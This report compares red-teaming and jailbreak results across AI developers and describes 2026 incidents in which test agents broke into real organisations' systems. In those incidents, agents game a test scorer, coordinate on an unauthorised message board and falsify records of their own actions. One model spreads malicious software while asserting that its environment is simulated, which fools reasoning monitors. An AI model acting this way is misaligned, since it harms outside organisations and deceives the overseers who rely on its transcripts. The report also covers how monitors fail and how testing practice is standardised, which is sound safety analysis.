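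OpenAI ran a jailbreak test on Claude, o3 and o4-mini using 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. An automatic grader gave Claude slightly worse scores than the other two, but OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader. In one case, a landlord wanted help hiding his reasons for turning away families and disabled people. Claude Opus 4 told him to apply the same lawful criteria to everyone, and the grader marked this as a successful attack. The grader recognised blunt refusals more reliably than answers like this one, and Claude gave blunt refusals less often.

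Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for this kind of error. If an attack's true success rate is α, the grader will on average report:

(share of real successes it recognises) × α + (share of failures it counts as successes) × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks really succeed half the time against each of two products, and the grader judges 80% of the answers correctly for each. For the first product, the grader counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, which gives a reported success rate of 46%. For the second, it counts 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The second product appears much worse, even though the two are equally safe and the grader is equally accurate on both.

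Grader errors distort results more as models get better at resisting attacks. If an attack truly succeeds 1% of the time and the grader wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes, the measured success rate will be about 3%, and two-thirds of the recorded successes will be false. A developer with a very secure model may mostly be measuring its grader's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers check the grader separately for each model and publish the results, which few jailbreak studies do.

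Anthropic's half of the exercise had a potential conflict of interest because Claude Opus 4 was both the grader and one of the models under test. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used a Claude-based agent to hold about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with each model, plus 250 longer ones. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations. They rarely let it see which model it was scoring, but language models can favour answers that resemble their own. Any such bias wasn't strong enough to decide the outcome. OpenAI's o3 often did as well as Anthropic's best models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests.

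Bowman and colleagues also say the absolute scores are meaningless because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting instructions. They trust only clear differences between models. They left out OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, o3-pro, because it didn't work with Anthropic's tools, and they tested Claude without extended reasoning. The exercise compared models and settings that were convenient to test, which might not be the ones a customer would use.

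OpenAI ran into a similar problem in a test where the model had to act as a maths tutor and not give away the answers. Its models have a channel for app developers' instructions that Claude lacks, so OpenAI left the channel out of the main comparison. When OpenAI used it, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1, and GPT-4.1, which had done poorly without it, scored above 0.75. Leaving the channel out makes the comparison between models fairer, but customers learn more about the product they would buy when it is included. An AI developer therefore needs to state which setup it used.

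The exercise was still worthwhile because each company found weaknesses in its own models, and OpenAI discovered a flaw in its grader that it might have missed by testing only its own models. OpenAI said that more standard tools would make future rounds easier. But there seems to have been no second round, even though both companies have since released much more capable models.

### Red teaming or a shared test?

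Giving every developer the same test could avoid these problems, but Bullwinkel and colleagues, from Microsoft's red team, argue that this would no longer be red teaming. A benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already defined, they write, and no single set of benchmarks can fully assess a system's safety. In one of their cases, testers wanted to know whether a language model could run a phone scam by itself. They persuaded the model to take part and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech tools. A fixed list of questions would not have shown what the combination could do.

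Microsoft is right that red teaming helps find new problems, but a buyer choosing between two email assistants also needs to know which one better resists known problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that benchmarks make models easy to compare. Red teaming and benchmarks are compatible unless a company offers one as a substitute for the other. A product can score well on a benchmark even if nobody has looked for new attacks, and a long red-team report doesn't show that it is safer than its rivals.

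MLCommons has built a shared benchmark for how well AI systems resist jailbreaks. It grades the safety of each system's answers to ordinary harmful requests, then disguises the requests with publicly known jailbreaks and grades the new answers by the same rules. MLCommons calls the drop in performance the Resilience Gap, and reports that all 39 models it tested did worse under attack. Because every system is tested with the same requests, attacks and grading rules, the benchmark removes several of the differences that make developers' own figures hard to compare.

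The gap between a model's safety scores on ordinary and disguised harmful requests can be misleading by itself. For example, a model that answers 60% of ordinary harmful requests safely and 55% of disguised ones would have a gap of only five percentage points. A model that falls from 98% to 85% would have a gap of 13 points but be much safer in both conditions. Buyers would need both scores as well as the difference.

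Anyone comparing developers also needs to know which model received which score. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which MLCommons labels a draft release, reports results without naming the systems. This is reasonable for a new test, since an error in an early version could unfairly damage a company. But nobody can use anonymous results to choose a supplier, and anonymity removes most of the pressure on a company that scores poorly.

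Many benchmarks are also limited to one message per attack. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, gives MLCommons' AILuminate series as an example. Cisco compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation, and the difference in success rates ranged from −35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite to +55 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A ranking based on single-message attacks may therefore be of little use to a company whose customers have long conversations with its chatbot.

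### Why a public score invites training to the test

Once customers care about a score, developers have a reason to raise it with as little effort as possible, usually by training the model to refuse the attacks in the test or similar ones. A developer may also include such attacks in its training data without intending to improve a benchmark score, because publicly known attacks circulate widely online.

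OpenAI's results with GPT-Red suggest how large the effect can be. The company trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails against only 0.05% of them. That is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but weak evidence about other attackers, as the 3.8% and 27.0% figures show, even though these come from different kinds of test.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology found that a tool that produces more successful attacks can produce worse training data. Help Net Security reports that they set two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. One tool broke 69% of the tasks and found 7,132 working attacks, while the other broke 33% and found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's attacks and tested both copies against three attacks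 that neither had seen.

In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 difficult tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the other copy. With so few tasks, a gap of that size in one test could be luck, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four set-ups. They think the more successful tool kept finding the same few tricks in different words. If so, a developer could claim to have trained its product against thousands of attacks while having fixed only a handful of weaknesses.

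A product can also score well on security by failing to do its job. An assistant that refuses to read any emails will never obey an instruction hidden in one. In the same research, a detection tool called PromptGuard blocked one type of attack very well but discarded so much material that the agent completed only 16% of its real tasks while under attack. Any shared test should therefore report how much ordinary work the product still does.

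Keeping the test secret makes it harder to train for, and replacing the attacks regularly limits the damage when they leak. Gray Swan has done some of both. After the competition, it published the test environments but only 95 of the successful attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. It also planned new competitions every quarter. However, it gave participating developers the attacks on their own models to help them improve their defences. This was the right decision for security, but a participant's next score on similar attacks may overstate its progress relative to other developers.

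Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for the 17 benchmarks in its public tracker itself, but developers still have an incentive to train for them. The best check is to have a new red team test each model after the scores are published. If a model does very well on the benchmark but poorly against the new team, its developer has probably trained for the benchmark.

### Comparisons that hold up

Comparisons between developers are most trustworthy when the same people test each product, with the same budget and at about the same time. Using the same testers keeps skill, the success rule and the grader roughly constant, although the testers still have to check that the grader treats each product's answers fairly. Timing matters because attacks improve quickly, as CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% showed, and developers often update a product without changing its name.

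Giving attackers an equal budget for each product is usually fairer than testing every product with the same list of attacks. If CAISI had used only the existing attacks, it would have missed most of the upgraded Sonnet's weakness. Attackers should have the same amount of time to study each product. FAR.AI takes a related approach in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates the cost of attacks in dollars. A dollar figure is easier to interpret than a percentage based on an unknown number of attempts, but better attack tools could change the costs and perhaps the order of the products.

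By these criteria, the competition's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 resisted prompt injection better than Gemini 2.5 Pro is well supported, because the difference was large and persisted when the researchers changed the test set. Gray Swan's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is also useful, since both rates were measured with 15 attempts allowed. Comparing a jailbreak rate in one company's system card with a rate in another's is usually worthless unless the same outside tester produced both.

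Some findings are useful without a comparable success rate. If a red team gets an assistant to send a customer's invoices to a stranger, the developer has something to fix, whether the attack works once in ten attempts or once in a thousand. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their criticism because its purpose is to show that a failure is possible. Most of the published case studies are of this kind, and they mislead only when someone uses them to rank companies.

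A buyer choosing between two email assistants could get a useful comparison before the industry agrees on a method. It could hire one outside team, give it a week with each product, and switch on the safeguards that customers would have. The team would try to steal the same dummy invoices from each assistant and count an attempt as successful only if an invoice reached an outside address. It would report the results after one, 15 and 50 attempts, along with how many normal emails each assistant handled correctly. If the ranking changed between one attempt and 50, the buyer would have to decide whether its customers were more likely to face mass spam or a persistent attacker.

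## How lessons from the failed tests of 2026 reached other companies

In 2026, during cybersecurity tests, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached the systems of real organisations that had never agreed to take part. Developers switch off many safeguards in these tests to measure the most a model can do, so a mistake in the set-up can cause real damage. Any company that runs such tests would want to hear about another company's mistake, so the incidents are a good chance to see whether a published failure changes what other developers do, and how quickly.

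### From one disclosure to the next

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own models were responsible and disclosed this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). The models had been taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well they can exploit software flaws, and had attacked Hugging Face to find material that would help them cheat.

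Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July. According to the security company Rescana, Anthropic confirmed three incidents the next day and notified its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic made the incidents public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other AI labs to run similar reviews. The search covered 141,006 test runs, as Willison (2026) noted on his blog, and six of them had led to a break-in.

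Meta disclosed a case of its own on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, a company that runs security tests on AI models. Google's case came from a test in May that also involved Irregular. Google confirmed it in September, after a press report.

| Case | Event | First disclosed | By whom | Cause stated | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face | Models cheating on tests, some of them impossible, with too little monitoring | Monitoring of models' reasoning during tests, faster alerts, stricter isolation |
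| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic | Internet access left open by mistake; later also recklessness and biased reasoning in the models | Live monitors that can stop a test; conditions for outside testers |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | September | Anthropic | The same mistake | As above |
| Meta | Not established | 5 August | Meta | A misconfiguration by Irregular | Not established |
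| Google | May | September | The press, then Google | Not established | Not established |

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate. Within three days of the disclosure, Anthropic had found break-ins that it had missed for up to three months. OpenAI's first post gave other developers few methods to copy, but knowing that such incidents could happen was enough to make Anthropic check its records.

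The evidence for the other two companies is weaker. Meta went public six days after Anthropic's appeal, but it could have started looking as soon as it read about Hugging Face, or Irregular could have alerted it. Google's confirmation followed a press report, which probably explains its timing, but a competitor's disclosure may already have led Google to the problem.

The same dates also support a harsher reading. The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that nothing in its answers to him suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The disclosures began when a victim detected an attack and announced it within three days of its end. Three days after that announcement, OpenAI's security staff received the alert that led them to discover what had happened.

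Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. In August, while collecting records for an outside review, it found transcripts that the search had skipped. They included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious. Any company that ran one quick search in July or August and found nothing has good reason to search again.

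### The contractor behind several of the tests

Meta and Google both had trouble in tests that involved Irregular. Anthropic says a single partner built all four tests in which its models broke into real systems, but its August post doesn't name the partner. Casar asks in his letter whether anyone at "Anthropic or Irregular" noticed unusual activity in those test environments, so he evidently takes Irregular to be the partner. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described other incidents involving Irregular and the AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack. If so, all four developers may have had a problem in a test connected with Irregular, though a personal blog is weak evidence for that.

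The cases could look alike because Irregular, a contractor with many customers, reused one faulty set-up across clients, or because it made several separate mistakes. Finding out which would require comparing the set-ups it used for each developer.

A shared contractor can also spread a warning. After Anthropic alerted its partner on 27 July, the partner could have checked its other clients' tests straight away, which would be consistent with Meta's disclosure nine days later. But contractors usually promise their clients confidentiality, which may prevent them from telling one developer about another's failure. Casar had asked Anthropic whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk, and complained that it didn't fully answer.

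### What an earlier warning could have changed

The clearest missed opportunity came in January, about six months before Anthropic discovered any of its incidents. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. If someone had noticed the open connection in January and checked the partner's other tests, the three later incidents would probably not have happened. The same check might have prevented Google's incident in May, but only if Google's test had the same fault, which is a guess.

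OpenAI, by contrast, ran its test in its own environment and hadn't left the internet open by mistake, so a warning about a contractor's settings would not have helped. A broader warning that models under test had attacked real companies might have persuaded OpenAI to watch its tests more closely. It already used automated monitors to read its models' reasoning during much of their training, but not during these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

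OpenAI had several warnings before the main attack on Hugging Face, according to its technical report. Around late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents that should have been working alone left notes for each other. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had compromised an internal service. Staff took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The main attack began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

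The leaders who handled the July alert did not realise that the agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen them do it in May. A warning from a competitor might not have reached those leaders either. The lesson most worth copying from OpenAI may therefore be organisational. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Other developers could adopt that rule without new technology.

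### Three accounts of the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face published its own account in July. The main conclusion of Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, was that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do (Fortune, 2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a 91-page joint report the same day (Fortune, 2026).

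The outside investigators were two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that they spent six days at OpenAI, which had planned for two. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and they spoke to nine of its researchers. They could not run the internal model behind most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could search its own systems, and the security company CrowdStrike helped it check its findings.

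Both reports attribute most of the damage to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wijk and colleagues estimate accounted for about 5% of the agents. Both also blame impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI weighs the agents' motives differently from Wijk and colleagues. In July, OpenAI said that its models had broken in to get the test's solutions, and in August it still called looking up solutions online a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents were more focused on learning how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, a motive OpenAI also described in August. The difference matters to other developers because a company that worries only about stolen answers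 will protect those but may leave the scoring system and test records exposed.

According to the outside report, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to trick the scorer, not people. Still, Anthropic found its own incidents by reading transcripts, and any company that does the same now has to consider whether its transcripts are accurate.

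OpenAI limited what the outsiders could examine. It set the dates, agreed with them on seven questions and could remove any information that wasn't already public. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. One cut they note concerns how the internal model was trained. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although Sol had taken part in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. They took no payment, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out.

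The investigation did not cover the warnings of May and June or OpenAI's response to them. Other companies could learn a great deal from that part of the story, but they have to rely on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI's admissions are more believable because they are embarrassing, but an outsider might have found more. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to include running the models involved and searching their training data, and this one included neither.

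The practice of inviting outside investigators has since spread to Anthropic, which offered METR better terms, at least on paper. Their agreement covers eight weeks instead of six days, and they can extend it. It gives METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information.

### Advice that other testers can use

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. According to Nolan (2026), it also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, becoming the second of the leading developers, after OpenAI, to reveal such a step. Pausing presumably puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its main competitor has just paused too.

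Anthropic has restarted the outside tests under new conditions. It asks every organisation that tests an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

1. Keep the test off the internet by default, and verify this before each evaluation begins.
2. Have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment first, under close human supervision.
3. Confirm that each task has a solution.
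4. Tell the model what it may and may not touch, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a description ("You do not have internet access").
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end the test if it goes out of bounds.

Evidence from other developers' models supports some of this. OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks strongly support the third condition. On the fourth, Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet access, and some reasoned that whatever they reached must be part of a simulation. Wording also mattered in the AI Security Institute's simulated tests, where GPT-6 Astra attacked outside projects far less often when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. That experiment didn't compare Anthropic's two wordings, but adding a sentence to the instructions takes very little effort.

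The fifth condition is harder to get right. Anthropic tried several monitors on the records of its incidents, and the new live ones caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and these monitors treated that as true.

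OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It found its monitors very effective on the Hugging Face records, but some of the agents in those records had openly written that their actions were unauthorised. A developer that copies OpenAI's monitoring should therefore also test it on a model whose reasoning includes the false claim that no real system is at risk.

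Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents was also partly wrong. In July, it called them closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated. It withdrew this in September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the models' recklessness and biased reasoning as well as the open connection.

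A developer that had read only the July post might have corrected its network settings and never examined its model's behaviour. Rescana's summary repeats the July explanation. Anthropic says its early analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That was probably right, since other companies could start checking their own tests at once, but they then have to come back for the corrections. Dubach argues, in discussing OpenAI's updates, that a dated correction preserves a record of what a company knew and when.

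Anthropic's conditions apply only to organisations that test its models. But a tester that works for several developers would probably find it easier to run one secure set-up for all of them than a separate one for Anthropic. It could then test competitors' models under the same conditions, even if those competitors had never read the post.

### The Forum's private channel

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members, which also include Amazon and Microsoft, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information in confidence. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts sharing to these firms and lists three categories of information: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could cause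 large-scale harm, such as offensive hacking and acting autonomously.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for purposes related to safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from 12 May, lists nine such purposes, including improving safeguards, tests and monitoring. The brief distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting, which means formally notifying a government body and is often required by law. The Forum argues that many near misses will fall below the threshold for a formal report, and that companies should share them voluntarily.

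A model that attacks real companies fits the agreement's third category well. A contractor's faulty settings are a less obvious fit, because the first category covers flaws in the models themselves. Irregular and the AI Security Institute, which run many of the tests, are not members, so a warning sent through the channel would not have gone to them.

The public can't tell whether any member used the channel for these incidents. Anthropic probably didn't learn of them through the channel, since it credits OpenAI's public disclosure. In OpenAI's defence, it went public only a day after learning of its role, and its incident leaders had not been aware of the significance of what its staff saw in May.

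The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It gave neither the number of warnings nor an example of a fix. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) has a page on the information-sharing agreement, also without figures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The Forum's most specific example is from before the agreement, when it helped notify researchers at other member firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's threat reports.

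Chris Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a congressional hearing in June that he had joined because the world would need trusted channels to carry information about AI risks from industry to the public and policymakers. The Forum publishes its briefs, but its list of publications on 10 September included nothing about the summer's incidents. Its newest brief, from 31 July, was about AI agents and biological tools, and its guidance on agent security came out in June, before any of the companies had disclosed a case.

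The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies. Sharing it with the contractors and public institutes that test models would probably have done more to prevent the incidents of 2026. The Forum has good reasons to keep the content of warnings secret, but it could, without helping attackers, publish how many warnings its members sent each year, how long they took to send them, and how many led to a fix.

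## How shared practice becomes a formal standard or a legal duty

A company can ignore a better test it hears about from a competitor, but that gets harder once a customer puts the test into a contract or a legislature puts it into law. Customers and legislatures both prefer to cite a document that a recognised standards body has agreed on. Two international documents on red-teaming AI are in preparation, but neither was close to publication by the summer of 2026. The European Union and several US states have passed laws without waiting for them.

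### The route through ISO

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, and each has one vote. A company takes part by sending staff to its national body.

A document starts as a proposal, usually from one of the members. If enough others support it, a working group of experts writes a draft and revises it as comments come in, and then the members vote. Under ISO's rules, a full International Standard needs the approval of at least 75% of the national bodies that vote on the draft, and they vote again on the final text. The two red-teaming projects would each produce a technical specification, a type of document that ISO uses for subjects still in development. A technical specification needs the approval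 of only two-thirds of the committee members who vote.

Part 2 of the same series, an overview of testing AI systems, illustrates the last steps. National bodies voted on it from 9 June to 4 August 2025, and ISO/IEC published it that November. ISO/IEC reminded voters on the draft's cover that national regulations may one day refer to such a text. Part 2 costs 159 Swiss francs, and following it is voluntary until a regulation or contract refers to it.

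### Two projects on red teaming

Part 7 of the series, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, covers only red teaming. ISO/IEC describes it as "technology-agnostic guidance" for all types of AI system. It will define the terms and explain how to choose objectives and routes of attack, plan and run the exercise, document and report the findings, and fit red teaming into a system's development. ISO registered the project on 15 April 2025. Sixteen months later, DIN still listed the ISO/IEC project as an approved work item, meaning the members had agreed to write it but hadn't yet reached a committee draft.

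Part 8 covers benchmarking and red teaming for systems that take text and produce text, such as chatbots and summarisers. Singapore presented it at SC 42's meeting of 20–24 April 2026, according to SmartCitiesWorld. The article calls it the first international standard of its kind for generative AI, which is premature because in June ISO/IEC listed it at the same early stage as Part 7, with a draft from the working group.

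Part 8 also depends on Part 7. The ISO/IEC proposal says that Part 8 will build on "existing standards" and gives Part 7 as an example, although Part 7 had no agreed text. If Part 7 is delayed, the experts working on Part 8 will have to wait or write their own account of red teaming. If they write their own, the series could end up with two accounts.

The proposal limits red teaming to attacks made through prompts, because that is how governments and companies mostly do it. It leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs that data from the model's answers. It's also unclear how Part 8 would treat the email assistant. The assistant can act as well as draft text, for example by sending a customer's invoice to a stranger, and the proposal has nothing specific on systems that act.

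### What a guidance document can and can't require

In ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Part 7 is presented as guidance only, so an auditor would have little to certify a company against, while Part 8 is presented as both requirements and guidance. A customer can still make guidance binding by contract. For example, a bank's contract might require its supplier to red-team the email assistant in line with Part 7 and hand over the report. A supplier that skipped the exercise would then be in breach.

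The bank couldn't use either document, as currently scoped, to demand a particular result. The proposal for Part 8 rules out "specific quantitative technical details", and gives a minimum number of prompts as an example. Suppose a product complies with 10% of harmful requests. A tester who tries ten random harmful requests has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of seeing no failures. With 100 requests, the chance is about 0.003%. Both testers could claim to have followed the specification, even though the first could well report no failures.

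There is a decent reason to leave numbers out, since the right number of prompts depends on how rare and how damaging a failure would be. A figure that suits a shopping chatbot would be far too low for a model with knowledge of virology. But a specification could require testers to publish the number they chose and justify it, which would at least let the bank spot the tester who stopped at ten prompts. Such a rule would suit Part 7's clauses on reporting.

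### Where published cases enter

Published practice first serves as evidence that a standard is worth writing. The proposal for Part 8 argues that red teaming is already the main approach in industry, government and academia, and notes that developers typically cite red teaming in their system cards. It refers to the Japanese institute's guide, two joint testing exercises by the international network of government institutes, and free testing tools. It also reports that methods are fragmented and that model developers increasingly ask for standard ones.

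Singapore's own work had a more direct influence. Part 8 builds on testing toolkits from its Infocomm Media Development Authority, the regulator that had worked with Anthropic on red teaming in four languages. Governments have been useful intermediaries because a regulator or institute can run tests with companies, turn the experience into a guide or toolkit, and propose it through a national standards body. A company that only posts a case study on its website depends on an expert in the working group having read it.

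Cases can also influence a standard during drafting and voting, when national bodies send comments. An expert who thought Part 8 too narrow could cite the web page that took over OpenClaw and ask for a clause on agents that run commands. One well-documented failure is enough to show that a draft is missing something. The influence would be hard to trace, though, because standards don't usually name the incident behind a clause.

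### What came of CAISI's request for case studies

The US government has asked for case studies. CAISI, the centre that ran the agent-hijacking tests, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 8 January 2026 it published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked developers, users and security researchers for "concrete examples, best practices, case studies, and actionable recommendations" by 9 March. CAISI said the answers might inform its evaluations, technical guidelines and best-practice documents. The request covered only agents that can change something outside themselves. The email assistant would qualify because it sends messages, but a chatbot that only produces text would not.

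CAISI probably didn't receive the most useful cases, because it said it would post all relevant comments online without redaction and told contributors to leave out anything confidential. Nobody could safely describe an unfixed weakness in a public comment. CAISI was aware of the general problem, since it asked which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public.

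*Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the Technology Policy Institute's review of the filings, reports that Google wanted benchmarks designed for agents. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted an extension of MITRE's ATLAS and a public database of AI vulnerabilities, like the existing one for software flaws. Researchers at Princeton asked for protocols to measure reliability and argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time.

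Princeton's figures show why standards bodies hesitate to put numbers in their standards. To say with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. To say the same for once in 100,000 tasks, the tester needs about 300,000. These trials use ordinary tasks, so they would give much less assurance against an attacker who adapts.

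CAISI's first published result was *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which covers the responses to its request for best practices. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that ordinary cybersecurity practice still applies but needs adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

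More documents followed, but none of them is a standard for red teaming. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposed a four-stage method that each organisation can use to design its own assessment. In November, NIST released a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary. This is necessary because, without a common vocabulary, the same attack can be given different labels, as with Microsoft's image attack, which has one label in its title and another in its catalogue code.

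Accidents during testing drew the quickest response. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) appeared in October, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It sets out ten voluntary practices, including checking containment before restarting an agent, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. (The US government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits.

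Anthropic and Microsoft had told CAISI in their filings that federal definitions didn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, so the January request may have contributed to the new definition. Other influences on the guidance included a workshop NIST held in May and feedback from a task group on agent containment, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans a standing group to exchange lessons from incidents. Three federal agencies can publish voluntary advice in a few months because they don't need 35 countries to agree on it.

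### NIST's planned testing standard

NIST also wants a formal standard on AI testing, and has tried to speed up the process. Under a project announced in March 2025, it writes a "zero draft" that is as complete as it can make it, then submits it to the standards bodies as a proposal. NIST's *Outline* (2025) says the draft would go to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposed it and SC 42 accepted it, the usual drafting and voting would begin, and NIST would have no more influence over the text than an ordinary contributor.

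This standard is unlikely to tell companies how to attack a model. NIST wrote that the field is "developing too rapidly" for a specific or technical document, and left individual methods for an appendix. Another appendix will contain worked examples, and NIST invited suggestions for them, so a good case study could be included with few changes.

The outline's vocabulary could cause some trouble for red teams. NIST defines testing as a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for measuring some characteristic. A benchmark fits that definition, but the work of a red team that changes its approach after every failed attempt doesn't fit it well and is closer to what NIST calls evaluation. NIST adds that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with one another and with how other fields use the term, and it hopes to avoid these conflicts.

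NIST took comments on the outline until September 2025, but its project page still had only that outline on 30 July 2026. A standard is unlikely to be published before 2028, given how long Part 7 has spent at the start of the same committee's process.

NIST's other zero draft is further along and may matter more for case studies. It offers templates for public documentation of AI models and datasets, listing fields that a developer should or could fill in. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026), it was the first document the project released, and comments were open until 16 September. A template is easier to agree on than a test, because companies that disagree about how to attack a model can still agree to report how many attempts they made.

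Politics may also have slowed progress on testing. According to MeriTalk, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in July 2025 that NIST should move from evaluating risks to developing standards and measurements, and look at standardising evaluations later.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act is the most explicit about red teaming. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

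The Act therefore requires standardised protocols that mostly don't exist yet. The EU filled the gap with a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security commits signatories to testing for severe risks, reporting on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and using independent outside evaluators. They don't have to use outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one already assessed or if they can't find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but companies that don't sign are still bound by Article 55 and have to prove compliance another way.

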